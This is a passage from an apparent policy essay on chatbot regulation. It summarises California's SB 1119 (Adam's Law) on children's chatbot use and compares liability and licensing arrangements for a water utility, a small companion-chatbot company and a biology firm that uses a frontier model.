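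Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law on children's use of chatbots, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Under the law (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. By default, a child may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. These duties start on 1 July 2027.

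The law also requires independent audits and lets prosecutors, injured children and their parents sue, as CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes. The law deleted the earlier law's separate duties toward users known to be minors, which removed some of the overlap. An operator can reuse a risk assessment that it prepared under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. It can also cover a group of comparable chatbots with one assessment.

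Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. This shows that a large company expects to be able to comply, but it doesn't resolve the startups' objection, since an audit that OpenAI could easily afford could use up much of a five-person company's budget.

Utah, New York and Maine, like California, took up chatbot legislation in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). A company that serves the whole country may have to comply with laws that define chatbots in several ways.

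### Three companies, three arrangements

The table applies the five questions to the water utility, to a five-person company that sells a companion chatbot built on a frontier model, and to a company with access to advanced biology capabilities.

| Question | Water utility | Small chatbot company | Biology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm? | Floods, or a town without water | A user's death | Possibly thousands of deaths |
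| Can the developer see and stop it? | Barely; it doesn't see the control room | Partly; it sees text but may not know a user's age | Often, while the work stays on its service |
| Does it gain by looking away? | A little | Yes, because long conversations bring in more fees | A little, but a disaster could ruin it |
| How many companies? | Thousands | Possibly many thousands | Perhaps a few hundred |
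| Can a regulator reach them? | Easily | With difficulty, especially abroad | Yes, if the developer supplies only companies it has identified |
| Best arrangement | General license and registration | Direct duties that users can enforce | Individual license, with checks by the developer |

A waterworks can't move abroad or hide, and in most countries a public authority already inspects it, so a direct duty is easy to enforce. The general license should require the utility to staff the control room and keep the pressure limits, while a separate duty should require the software company to build the hold into the agent. The regulator can require registration only for agents that control the pumps, not for those that only read gauges. The developer would keep the duties it can perform, such as reporting the model's known faults. If a utility hires someone to write its agent, the same duties apply,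 because they depend on who runs the water supply.

The chatbot company has a stronger reason than the developer to ignore signs of harm, because a lonely user who talks for six hours a day may be its best customer. Its contract with the developer gives that user's family no rights. Under California's 2025 law, 300 injured users with one violation each could claim at least $300,000, enough to make a small company take the risk seriously before anyone sues. But a judgment may be worthless if the company has no money or if its servers and owners are overseas. The developer should therefore have a duty to cut off a chatbot company that ignores a court order.

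Small operators need duties they can afford. California lets an operator skip checking ages if it gives every user the protections meant for children. This is cheap to build but may drive away adults who want to talk for more than an hour. A regulator could help more by publishing a standard risk assessment and a set of test conversations. The developer should test how its model generally responds to suicidal users, and the operator should test the personality and instructions it has added, so that a startup pays only for testing its own changes.

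A contract works best for the biology company, but even there it is not enough. The developer can vet the company and can close its account within minutes. But a dishonest employee needs only one useful answer, and will still have it after the account is closed. The law should require the company to hold its own license, name a responsible scientist, control who uses the account and report suspected misuse to the regulator as well as the developer. With a few hundred applicants, officials can read every application.

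The developer's duty could be based on EU rules for chemicals that can be made into explosives, which Williams and colleagues cite as a precedent. Under those rules, suppliers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a license before the sale and report suspicious transactions. Similarly, the developer would have to check a biology license number before loosening the model's safeguards. If the regulator suspended the license, the developer would have to restore the safeguards at once.

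Foreign applicants are harder to regulate because the regulator might have no power to inspect a laboratory abroad, even if the laboratory signs every promise the developer asks for. The developer could supply the model if the laboratory's own government runs an equivalent licensing scheme and has agreed to share inspection results. Where no such scheme exists, the laboratory could send its questions to a licensed partner, which would run the model and review the answers before passing them on. Some honest researchers would wait longer for their results, and those in poorer countries would probably wait longest.
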